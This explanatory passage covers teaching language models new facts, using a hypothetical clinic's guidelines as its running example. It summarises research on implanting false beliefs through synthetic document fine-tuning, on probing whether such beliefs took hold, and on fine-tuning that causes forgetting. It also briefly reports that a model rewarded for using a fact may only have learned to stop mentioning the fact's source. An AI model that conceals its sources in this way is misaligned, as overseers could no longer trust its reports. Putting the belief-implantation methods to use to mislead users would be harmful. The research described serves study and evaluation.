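Yes-or-no questions can make a model look better informed than it is. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, wording each fact ten ways. The models consistently learned to confirm a correct answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the answer themselves, and the training loss did not show when this gap opened or closed. A clinic that tests its model by asking whether a dose is right could stop training before the model can state the dose itself.

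### Turning a small corpus into a large one

A guideline may state a new dose only once. The clinic would have to use a language model to restate it in many wordings, in several orders and in answer to different questions. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called EntiGraph. A language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they are related, with the document in its prompt. For a guideline, one text might connect the drug with kidney function, and another might connect kidney function with the interval between blood tests.

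Yang and colleagues expanded 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the expanded text for two passes, with some general web text mixed in. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books, without the books in the prompt, rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, where guessing would give 25. Training on the original books made the model slightly worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but the benefit grew much more slowly with added text than it did for the expanded text.

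They explain the gain with a simple model in which the sources state some links between pairs of concepts, and training memorises exactly the links it sees. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a synthetic text can state the link from A to C. After *t* such texts, the share of links the model knows is roughly

Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σ_k μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t),

where p is the share stated in the sources, C is the further share that follows from them, a_k is the chance that one text supplies a link of type *k*, and μ(k) is the proportion of links of that type. The easy links come quickly and the remote ones slowly, so each extra million tokens adds less. No amount of rewriting gets beyond p + C, because it only rearranges what the documents contain.

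Retrieval did slightly better than EntiGraph and took far less work. The original Llama model scored 60.4 percent when a search system supplied passages from the books. EntiGraph alone gave about 80 percent of the gain from retrieval. Using both gave 62.6 percent.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared several kinds of training text. In their own method, Active Reading, the model proposes ways to study each document, such as drawing up a timeline or explaining it by analogy, and then writes the material. They generated about 4 billion words with each rewriting method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result:

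| Training text | Obscure Wikipedia questions, % correct | Company filings, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

Questions and answers did much better than paraphrases on the Wikipedia facts, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found about format, but had no advantage on the filings, where many questions also required reasoning. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading probably did best because its text was more varied. The question-and-answer text covered slightly more of the tested answers, so coverage doesn't explain the result. The Wikipedia scores probably overstate how well all the methods would teach a model a brand-new guideline, since pretraining almost certainly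 included those articles.

The rewriting process can be simple. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts, including ones for a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. Training on 3,200 rewrites of each of 200 Wikipedia passages raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about them from 31.3 to 91.3 percent, about the same as when the model had the passage in its prompt. The same quantity of plain paraphrases reached 86.9 percent, so for simple questions on short passages, quantity may matter more than the rewriting method. Variety still mattered, because a generator trained by reinforcement learning to write useful study text did well at small scale but produced near-copies of the same text, and accuracy levelled off at 74.2 percent.

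These quantities are a problem for the clinic. Expanding all 140 million tokens of guidelines at Yang and colleagues' ratio of about 350 to one would produce about 49 billion tokens. Tang and colleagues' ratio of 4,000 to one would produce 560 billion. Expanding only a thousand carefully chosen guidelines at the lower ratio would produce about 2.5 billion, which is much more realistic.

Rewriting sources can also introduce errors. In a study of Portuguese models, *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that rewriting good sources raised a 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor ones raised it by only 0.5. Performance on general-knowledge tasks sometimes fell slightly, perhaps because the rewriting had distorted facts. A medical rewrite could change 5 milligrams to 50, or replace current advice with older advice that the rewriting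 model learned from the web.

Asking the model to vet the text is unlikely to catch all of this. In *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026), Qwen3-14B questioned itself about unfamiliar scientific passages and checked the answers against what it already knew. Of the 20 genuine discoveries, 14 passed every check, but so did 13 of the 19 plausible fabrications. The clinic would do better to use a simple program to compare each number in a rewrite with the original guideline.

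### Passes, learning rate and general text

Training a model on the same text many times mostly teaches it the wording. Choi measured this by dividing a model's perplexity on a paraphrase by its perplexity on the original passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and it is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The ratio rises if training improves the model's predictions of the original much more than its predictions of the paraphrase. It was 2.20 before training and fell to 2.10 after one pass over questions and answers at a low learning rate. One pass over the raw passages at a high learning rate raised it to 2.94. The experiment used only 60 passages, but the clinic could calculate the same ratio after each pass and stop training when it rises.

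General text, of the kind used in pretraining, helps to protect the model's other abilities. Lin and colleagues made it 10 percent of the mixture in the comparison above. When they added more Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model remembered fewer facts from the original ones, so they raised the learning rate thirtyfold. The higher rate damaged the model's earlier abilities until they added much more general text. To their surprise, the extra general text also restored the model's recall of the original articles, although the training steps spent on those articles stayed at 5,000. They could not explain why. Because the original articles' share of the mixture fell from 80 to 2.5 percent, total training grew from 6,250 steps to 200,000.

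Diluting the guidelines without training for longer could have the opposite effect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition (2025)* treats a model as having limited capacity to divide between random facts and web text. If facts make up a share *r* of the mixture and one fact makes up a share *p* of those, that fact appears with frequency *rp*. Below a critical value of *r*, the best use of a small model's capacity is to predict the web text better and leave the facts unlearned. Above that value, the best use includes learning facts. The theory describes an ideal learner, so the clinic can't get a percentage from it, but it suggests that a small cut in the share of guidelines might cause a much larger drop in the number of facts learned.

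### Which facts a model learns quickly

Even with the same text and the same number of passes, a model learns some facts long before others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) followed individual facts through training to find out which. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each sign of disease a code (ataxia is HP:0001251). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on 800 pairs of signs and codes, with five wordings of the prompt for each, and tested every pair after each of 20 passes.

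Before training, they also asked the model for each code 50 times, with random sampling. If at least one answer was right, they counted the fact as latent knowledge, meaning that the weights held some trace of it even if the model's most probable answer was wrong. The model gave 2.8 percent of the codes correctly at the start, and by the twentieth pass it had given 71.9 percent correctly at least once. Latent facts took 2.9 passes to learn on average, and the others took 11.4. By the end, the model had learned 98.4 percent of the latent facts and 69.7 percent of the others. One pass was usually enough for facts where at least 5 of the 50 answers had been right.

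The researchers compared predictors using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, among facts not yet learned, one group is twice as likely as another to be learned in the next pass. The ratio for latent knowledge was 2.72, after adjusting for how often the term and its code appear in medical literature. Disease records that used the term helped almost as much, and it helped somewhat if the code appeared often. How often the term appeared on its own made no detectable difference. Pretraining on a lot of text about ataxia apparently doesn't prepare a model to learn its code unless the term and code also appear together.

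A second experiment used 800 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, and trained the model on only half of them. Of the 379 withheld codes that the model had got wrong before training, it got 22 (5.8 percent) right at some point during training, nearly all of them facts with latent knowledge. Of the 43 codes it had right at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Among these 43, codes in the training set were about a tenth as likely as withheld codes to go wrong at any given pass (hazard ratio 0.10). Latent knowledge gave no detectable protection against these errors.

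The figure of 0.10 is based on 22 trained facts and 21 withheld ones, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.32, so we can be fairly certain of the effect's direction but not its size. The researchers tried only one set of training settings, and they left out terms that never appear in the curated records, which would probably have been the hardest to learn. Codes are also unusual facts, because knowing the code for ataxia doesn't help predict any other code.

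Many medical facts follow a pattern, so a model can learn from a few examples how to treat the rest. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied when this happens. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an animal without telling the models. They taught the models that Paris goes with the crab in an invented novel, then tested whether the models would also match Munich with the crab, since both cities are in Europe.

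The models generalised in this way mainly when a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a model's internal state, could identify the continent from the place name before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with this generalisation at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. The models' ability to state the original fact correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support new learning "active" and facts that a model can only recite "inert". Their evidence is correlational, but the correlation is strong and holds after they control for recall, the number of examples and how common the names are.

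### Sorting the clinic's guidelines

The clinic can find out much of this before training. It could take the main recommendations from each guideline, ask the base model about each one 50 times and count the correct answers. One correct answer in 50 is good evidence that the model has learned a seven-digit code, but a model will often get a question with three plausible answers right by luck. For questions like that, the clinic should compare the count with the number expected from guessing.

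Recommendations that the model already gives some of the time should be easy to teach. They probably include advice that has circulated widely for a few years, and the clinic may need only a few wordings and training passes to make it the model's usual answer. Rules that apply to a category the model already represents clearly, such as a new blood test for everyone on a familiar class of drugs, should also be fairly easy. But the model could then apply the rule to the one drug in the class that the guideline exempts, so the corpus needs separate examples of exceptions.

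The hard facts to teach will be those the model never gets right in 50 attempts, especially exact numbers such as the dose of a new drug, the kidney-function reading at which to halve it, and the clinic's own referral codes. Most of the synthetic text should cover these facts, stating them in varied order and in both directions. If there are thousands of them, retrieval is probably a better way to supply them. The clinic should also keep guidelines that the model already gets right in the training set, because the Gene Ontology results suggest that it is more likely to forget those left out.

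The knee operation doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Suppose the base model recommends walking the next day in five answers out of 50. By the ontology study's measure, that is strong latent knowledge, and the model should learn the new advice in about one pass. But the other 45 answers might all recommend waiting six weeks, and a model rarely gives the same wrong medical code that often.

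## Replacing a fact the model already believes

If the clinic's base model recommends keeping weight off the leg for six weeks in 45 answers out of 50, training has to make the new advice likely and also suppress the old advice. Most of the experiments described so far didn't test this because they used invented people or obscure subjects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models claims that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, then tested how far those claims behaved like ordinary knowledge.

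Belief depth has three parts, though "belief" here is only shorthand for a pattern of behaviour and internal activity. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when someone argues against it or tells the model to doubt itself. Internal representation is whether the model's internal state for the claim resembles its state for true statements.

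### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues used false claims so that a model that repeated one was unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. For example, a model that starts recommending baking cakes at 450°F almost certainly learned that from the experiment. The researchers sorted the claims by how strongly they contradicted what the model had already learned, taking into account its knowledge cutoff, the date on which its pretraining data ends.

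| Class | Claims | Example | What pretraining contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history that rules the claim out |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 (they voted to keep them) | News reports of what really happened |
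| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States never put its April 2025 tariffs into effect | No reports of the event |

The knee advice would fall in the middle. Basic medicine doesn't rule out walking the next day, but many pages give different advice.

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. The Kansas description covered rural turnout and the abortion ban that supposedly followed. They then compared three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to accept the claims, usually one claim per model.

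The simplest method was prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Mechanistic editing changes selected weights directly, without training on documents. The researchers used a version called AlphaEdit, which identifies a layer that seems to hold an association and alters a matrix there so that the subject leads to a different object. The edit is meant to leave other facts unchanged. AlphaEdit requires short statements, so the researchers split each description into single sentences.

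In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on many model-written documents that all presuppose one claim. In one experiment, a language model listed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for roughly $80. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and used LoRA to train the model on the combined set. They also started each synthetic document with a marker that they excluded from the loss. Without the web text and the marker, the trained model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

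### Using the claim without being asked for it

The researchers tested generality with tasks that depended on the claim. A model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, explain the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and make Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built on a chain of assumptions. One estimate was of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

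The prompted models and the models trained on synthetic documents used the false claims widely in this kind of work, though they used egregious claims less often in practical tasks. The mechanistically edited models mostly failed to use the false claims. One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the model trained on synthetic documents said yes and cited the invented research. The edited model weighed both options without mentioning it. The results also held in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

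The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of different prompts used to write them. At the low end, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. A clinic that trained a model on paraphrases and tested it only with direct questions would miss this weakness.

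A judge model classified each answer as fitting the false version or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. That makes sense for measuring belief, but an ambiguous answer doesn't help a doctor who asks about the knee, so the clinic should count ambiguous answers as failures.

### Argument, search results and longer reasoning

In three tests that challenged the claim, prompted models often abandoned it, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to it, except for some egregious claims, and often defended it with details from those documents. In the first test, the system prompt included the sentence "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer from common sense. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

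Training on the egregious claims sometimes made the model's behaviour inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A clinic that ran only one of these tests could conclude either that the training had replaced the original belief or that it had not, depending on the test.

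The debates were also easier than they sound. In the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues published, the opponent complained that a 52–48 result was too narrow to justify such sweeping consequences, but never said that the amendment had lost. A doctor who disagrees about the knee is more likely to dispute the claim directly, by showing a page that says six weeks.

The researchers tried something closer to that by putting the model in a simulated agent, a program that can use tools, and having its web search return the true account. Belief in the implanted claim fell sharply. But search results supporting the false claim raised the original model's belief in it by about as much. The drop therefore shows that models rely heavily on documents they have just retrieved, not that the implanted claims were shallow. For the clinic, a live web search could bring back the six-week advice even after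 fine-tuning had worked. This is also a reason to put the current guideline in the prompt whenever the system can find it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced its belief in the claims. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one transcript about cakes, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

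This could mean that the model had thoroughly absorbed the claims, or only that developers don't train models to question what they recall, a possibility the researchers raise. Either way, the clinic shouldn't expect a reasoning mode to fix the knee advice, because a model that starts its reasoning from six weeks will probably still conclude six weeks.

### Reading the model's internal state

A truth probe is a linear probe that estimates whether a model represents a statement as true. If *h* is the list of numbers in one layer at the end of the statement, the probe computes

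P(true) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to statements whose truth they know. Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard probe to 200 simple statements about which broad category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or an artist. They then applied it to questions paired with either the implanted answer or the original one. An implanted claim passed only if the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the original answer false.

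Most claims passed a standard probe, except the most egregious ones. But they also passed in the prompted models, which stopped asserting the claims under pressure. So a standard probe alone can't distinguish deep belief from shallow belief.

The second kind of probe, which they call adversarial, is a stricter test because it is trained partly on implanted claims labeled with their real truth values. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones. For the probe, they added 20 facts they had not implanted, which made 60 topics. They fitted a probe to 59 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Slocum and colleagues write in their summary of the work that an accurate probe suggests the model's internal state still carries the real truth value, even if its answers don't show it.

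The adversarial probe detected most of the false claims. It missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. No single direction in the model's internal state separated any of those eight implanted falsehoods from facts.

The model may have believed some of the claims the probe caught, because a probe may pick up traces of how the model learned a claim. People can often tell which facts they learned last week from which they learned at school, and they believe both. The researchers found that their synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web text does, and that the probe relied partly on internal features linked to what is normal or unsurprising. They had implanted true claims in the same way to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic text. When they left the true claims out, the probe caught more of the false ones,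 so the synthetic documents had evidently left some trace.

A probe that finds no difference doesn't prove belief either. It can detect only differences that show up in a weighted sum, and this test used a much smaller model than the others.

### Whether the model is only playing along

A more basic objection is that a model could learn to act as if it believes the claim without believing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish belief from role-playing. As a modest improvement, it suggests implanting beliefs that would do harm, since a model may refuse to role-play those.

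Slocum and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on false claims with a copy that had not been fine-tuned but was told to pretend the claims were true. The pretending copy maintained the claims well on open questions but badly when it was also told to scrutinise its answers. In scenarios where a wrong answer would hurt someone, it gave up many of the subtle claims and false news events that the fine-tuned models kept. The fine-tuned models were therefore not just doing what the pretending copy did. They could still have learned a more persistent kind of role-play, and behaviour alone may never rule that out.

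Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" showed up inside a model while it was answering. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state partway through the network into the words that state makes more likely. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false statement in the prompt brought these words up strongly, but it didn't in a model that had trained on 10,000 documents about that statement. The words still showed up in the trained model for false statements it had not trained on, so fine-tuning hadn't removed its response to false statements in general.

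In their main experiment, they tried to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a labelled part of the prompt, and then put new false facts in that part of the prompt. The share of simple questions on which the model acted on the new fact rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When users pushed back, this method held up less well than training a model on the individual fact. It also doesn't count as override in the sense used here, because the fact has to be in the prompt. For a clinic, it would be closer to retrieval with a model that is more likely to act on the retrieved text.

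Whether the model is only playing a role matters to the clinic mainly because it may not keep to that role consistently. A model that has learned to imitate a guideline might give the new advice to a doctor who writes formally and the old advice to a worried relative. The clinic can test for this by varying who asks, without having to determine what the model believes.

### How often old answers return

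Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on a very large amount of text about one claim. Ordinary updates use far less text, and the old answers come back more often. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this on three standard collections of changed facts. CounterFact contains facts altered to be false, ZsRE contains questions and answers, and MQuAKE contains linked facts that a model has to combine.

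With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, success on the wordings used in training was 97 to 98 percent. The researchers then reworded the prompts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent, with the third column worked out as the remainder:

| Facts | New answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 25.29 | 9.81 | about 65 |
| ZsRE | 68.95 | 6.80 | about 24 |
| MQuAKE | 47.47 | 3.57 | about 49 |

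The old answer came back in up to a tenth of cases. The last column is at least as worrying, because on CounterFact about two thirds of the reworded prompts got neither the old answer nor the new one. Training had displaced the old fact without reliably teaching the new one, so a low rate of old answers is not enough to show that an update worked. The larger Llama 3.1 8B did better, giving the new answer 49 percent of the time on CounterFact and 91 percent on MQuAKE.

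If the CounterFact rate applied to the clinic, and its staff asked one reworded question about each of the twelve reversals, they would have about a 71 percent chance of getting outdated advice at least once. At the ZsRE rate, the chance would be 57 percent. These figures give only a rough sense of scale because the clinic's model and text are different.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the problem through the margin between the two answers to a question *x*:

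m = ln p(new | x) − ln p(old | x).

The model prefers the new answer when *m* is above zero. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the first term but does nothing directly about the second, and because the two answers tend to be similar, it can leave the old one with a high probability too. Suppose that training ends with a margin of γ. A later update, on some other subject, shifts the weights by Δ, and the new margin is at least

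γ + ∇m·Δ − (κ/2)‖Δ‖²,

where ∇m·Δ is the direct effect of the shift on the margin and κ limits how sharply the margin curves as the weights move. If the whole expression stays above zero, the new answer is safe. If γ is small, an unrelated update can be enough to bring the old answer back.

When they went on to train the CounterFact models on MQuAKE, old answers that had seemed to be gone came back in 11.48 percent of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.09 percent for Qwen3-4B. Their method explicitly trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one, which raises γ, and looks for weights where small shifts do little harm, which lowers κ. It cut those rates to 3.71 and 7.72 percent. After a single update, it cut the rate at which old answers returned on CounterFact from 9.81 to 1.28 percent.

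Their method needs a list of the old answers. An ordinary trusted corpus doesn't include one, because guidelines usually give current advice without listing the outdated advice that is still on the web.

### One guideline against 40,000 documents

The clinic has twelve documents that reverse old advice, each on a different subject, so the new knee advice appears in only one guideline. That guideline is about 7,000 tokens long, and perhaps a few of its sentences concern walking. Slocum and colleagues used nearly 3,000 times as much text, 20 million tokens per claim, in documents that were almost all about the claim. Half of the documents in their training set supported the claim, compared with one in 20,000 of the clinic's.

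They also tried smaller sets. The model typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. The clinic could reach a million tokens by repeating its one guideline about 140 times, but that mostly teaches the model to recite the guideline. Repetition does work up to a point. With the amount of training held constant, a much smaller set of documents, used repeatedly, was enough for the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, about a supposed habit among programmers, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered belief from 80 to 50 percent. Their smallest sets still contained hundreds of documents, so the experiment gives no evidence that one document is enough.

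Documents in an ordinary corpus also contradict one another. When Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor synthetic documents, making them consistent with one another and more direct about the claim helped a lot. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and changing how credible the named sources looked had little effect. The clinic's knee guideline may well mention that earlier guidance recommended six weeks, and its guidelines on nursing, physiotherapy and sick leave may still be based on that figure. Training on these documents strengthens the old advice, even though they are all reputable sources.

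The clinic has some advantages. Its claim is true, so it should fit with other things in the base model's pretraining data, such as newer papers on early movement after surgery. The experiments can't show how much this helps, because almost all of their behavioural tests used false claims. The base model also already gives the new advice some of the time. Slocum and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave the new claim when choosing between the two versions. This explained about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility predicted much less. The clinic can run the two-choice test for all twelve reversals in an afternoon.

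The clinic can also close most of the gap in quantity. Ten thousand documents for each of the 12 reversals would total 120,000 documents and 60 million tokens, and cost about $240 at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact for their comparison models, which held up better under push-back than the prompt-based one. Others also use the method regularly, and Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* collects tips from its own work. For the knee, the documents might include discharge letters, physiotherapy plans, notes to employers and exam questions, all of which assume the patient walks the next day. The clinic should also find and fix the other guidelines that still assume six weeks, and could add training pairs that mark the old answer as worse.

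Identifying the facts that need this treatment is harder. The hypothetical clinic already knows its twelve reversals, but a real clinic would have to find them while sorting its guidelines, by looking for recommendations on which the base model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Most developers who say they trained on reputable sources have probably neither looked for such facts nor done the rewriting, so the results for synthetic documents are weak evidence about their models.

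### Testing one corrected fact

The clinic should test the model with reworded questions and questions that require a calculation, as well as the direct, indirect and challenging questions that define override. Each question should have a different answer under the old and new advice.

| Test | Example | Old advice | New advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | When can a patient first put weight on the leg? | After six weeks | The next day |
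| Reworded | Day 1 after the op, she wants to stand up. OK? | No | Yes |
| Indirect | Write a discharge plan for a patient who lives alone. | Help at home, no standing on the leg | Short walks from the first day |
| Calculated | We do seven of these operations a week. How many patients at any time can't stand on the leg yet? | About 42 | About 1 |
| Challenged | My colleague always says six weeks. Are you sure? | Gives way | Keeps to the new advice and says that guidance has changed |

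The calculated question is a small Fermi estimate. It is useful because the answer is a number that nobody would have written in a training document, and the two versions of the answer are too far apart to confuse. For the indirect questions, the clinic can adapt a method from *What happens when you train models on false facts*, which used sets of 20 statements that should become more likely if the model has taken in the implanted claim. For the knee, one such statement might be that most patients with desk jobs return to work within two weeks.

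Some tests should challenge the model's answer with more than mild doubt. Sutradhar and Roger pushed back twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references, and counted a success only if the model gave the implanted answer at the start and still gave it at the end. They also asked questions that assumed the opposite of the implanted fact. A doctor might similarly ask which knee scooter is best for the six weeks a patient must keep weight off the leg, and a good answer has to correct that assumption before recommending anything. If the finished product can search the web, the search should return an outdated page in one test.

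A model that never changes its answer would pass all of these tests, so the clinic should also challenge it on a few wrong answers to see whether it accepts a correction. The clinic should also ask about a different operation for which six weeks is still right, since training may have led the model to apply the new advice there too.

The grader, whether a person or a model, should see a description of both versions without being told which is current, and sort each answer by whether it matches one version, the other, a mix of both or neither. The base model should answer the same questions. Ten questions are too few, because if the old advice appears in a tenth of answers, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of ten independent answers will contain it. With 30 answers, the chance is about 4 percent.

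The clinic must also keep the test questions out of the training data. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded one model for using a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt, and the model's belief scores went up. They warn that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. A clinic that keeps adding failed test questions to the next round of training could likewise raise its model's scores without changing what the model believes. It should write new questions each time, and run the whole set again after every later update, including updates unrelated to knees.

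## What fine-tuning damages and what it leaves behind

Even if the clinic's model passes every test on the knee, fine-tuning may have made its answers on other subjects worse. Doctors will also ask about things the guidelines never mention, such as the dose of an old antibiotic, which the base model learned in pretraining and the tuned model may now get wrong. Factual forgetting is when a model gives wrong answers after fine-tuning to questions it answered correctly before. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi saw it in the gene codes they had left out of training. Conversely, the model may stop recommending six weeks while its weights still encode that advice, and a later update could bring it back.

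### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

By 2023 several researchers suspected that teaching a model unfamiliar facts encourages it to make up answers in general. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts were unfamiliar, the researchers asked the model each question ten times, with different worked examples in each prompt, and recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They called a fact highly known if the most probable answer was right every time, maybe known if it was right only some of the time, weakly known if only random samples were ever right, and unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

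They then trained the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, at the best score on a separate set of questions, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, probably because the model had not yet learned most of them. By the fiftieth pass it had learned them all, and the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts had dropped from 95.6 to 55.8 percent on questions about highly known facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set.

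Gekhman and colleagues suggested stopping training early, removing facts the model didn't know, or replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The last option worked well in their test. The model declined to answer over 40 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8 percent however long they trained it. But a clinic that wants a model to learn new guidelines can't remove the new facts.

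### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and looked for ways to avoid the damage. They trained on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held out another set of highly known facts for testing. Accuracy on the known training facts shows whether the model has learned to answer in the required form, accuracy on the unknown facts shows whether it is learning anything new, and accuracy on the held-out facts shows how much existing knowledge it is losing.

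In Qwen2.5-1.5B, held-out accuracy peaked at 93 percent in the first pass or two, while the model was picking up the question format. As it began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. It stayed level when the researchers left the unknown facts out, so the cause was the new facts and not fine-tuning as such. These are the final results, in percent:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
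|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All weights, known facts only | None taught | 95.8 |
| LoRA, best setting tried | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Self-distillation adds a penalty to the loss when the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ; θ₁),

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² Σ_v q_v ln(q_v / p_v).

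L_task is the ordinary next-token loss. The teacher, θ₁, is an earlier copy of the model that Kaplan and colleagues froze after one pass over the known facts. The student, θ, is the model still in training. At each position, both models score every token *v* in the vocabulary. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ and converting them to probabilities gives q for the teacher and p for the student. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and q are identical and grows when p is low for tokens with high q. The researchers set τ to 0.5, which gives more weight to the teacher's most probable tokens, and the factor τ² offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the updates. The weight of the whole penalty, λ, was 1. A teacher frozen before any training worked worse because it hadn't yet learned the question format.

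With this penalty, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, and the student learned nearly as many new facts as before. The method also worked in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary training cut held-out accuracy to about 85 percent and self-distillation kept it near 95 percent. Under ordinary training, accuracy fell 18 to 19 points on facts that these two models knew less reliably, so a developer who tests only the facts a model knows best will underestimate the damage.

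For the clinic's twelve reversals, though, the penalty preserves the answers that training is supposed to change. Suppose the teacher gives the old knee advice a probability of 0.9 and the new advice 0.1, and these are the only two possibilities. At Kaplan and colleagues' settings, the combined loss at that point is lowest when the student gives the new advice a probability of about 0.63. A model that always chose its most probable answer would then give the new advice, but one that sampled its answers would still recommend six weeks in more than a third of them. The clinic should probably switch the penalty off for text about the reversals.

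Training only the attention layers suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without changing what it knows. These layers move information between positions in the text, while the feed-forward layers between them hold much of the factual knowledge. Trained this way, the small model scored 94.6 percent on the known training facts but learned only 1 percent of the unknown ones. A developer could therefore truthfully say a model was "trained on" 8,000 new facts when it had learned about 80. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still taught them enough new facts to cause forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

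Both methods also helped on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset in which facts are incidental. Training on 15,000 of its examples lowered held-out accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak. The drop was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training, though the test had only 229 questions.

### Which old facts suffer

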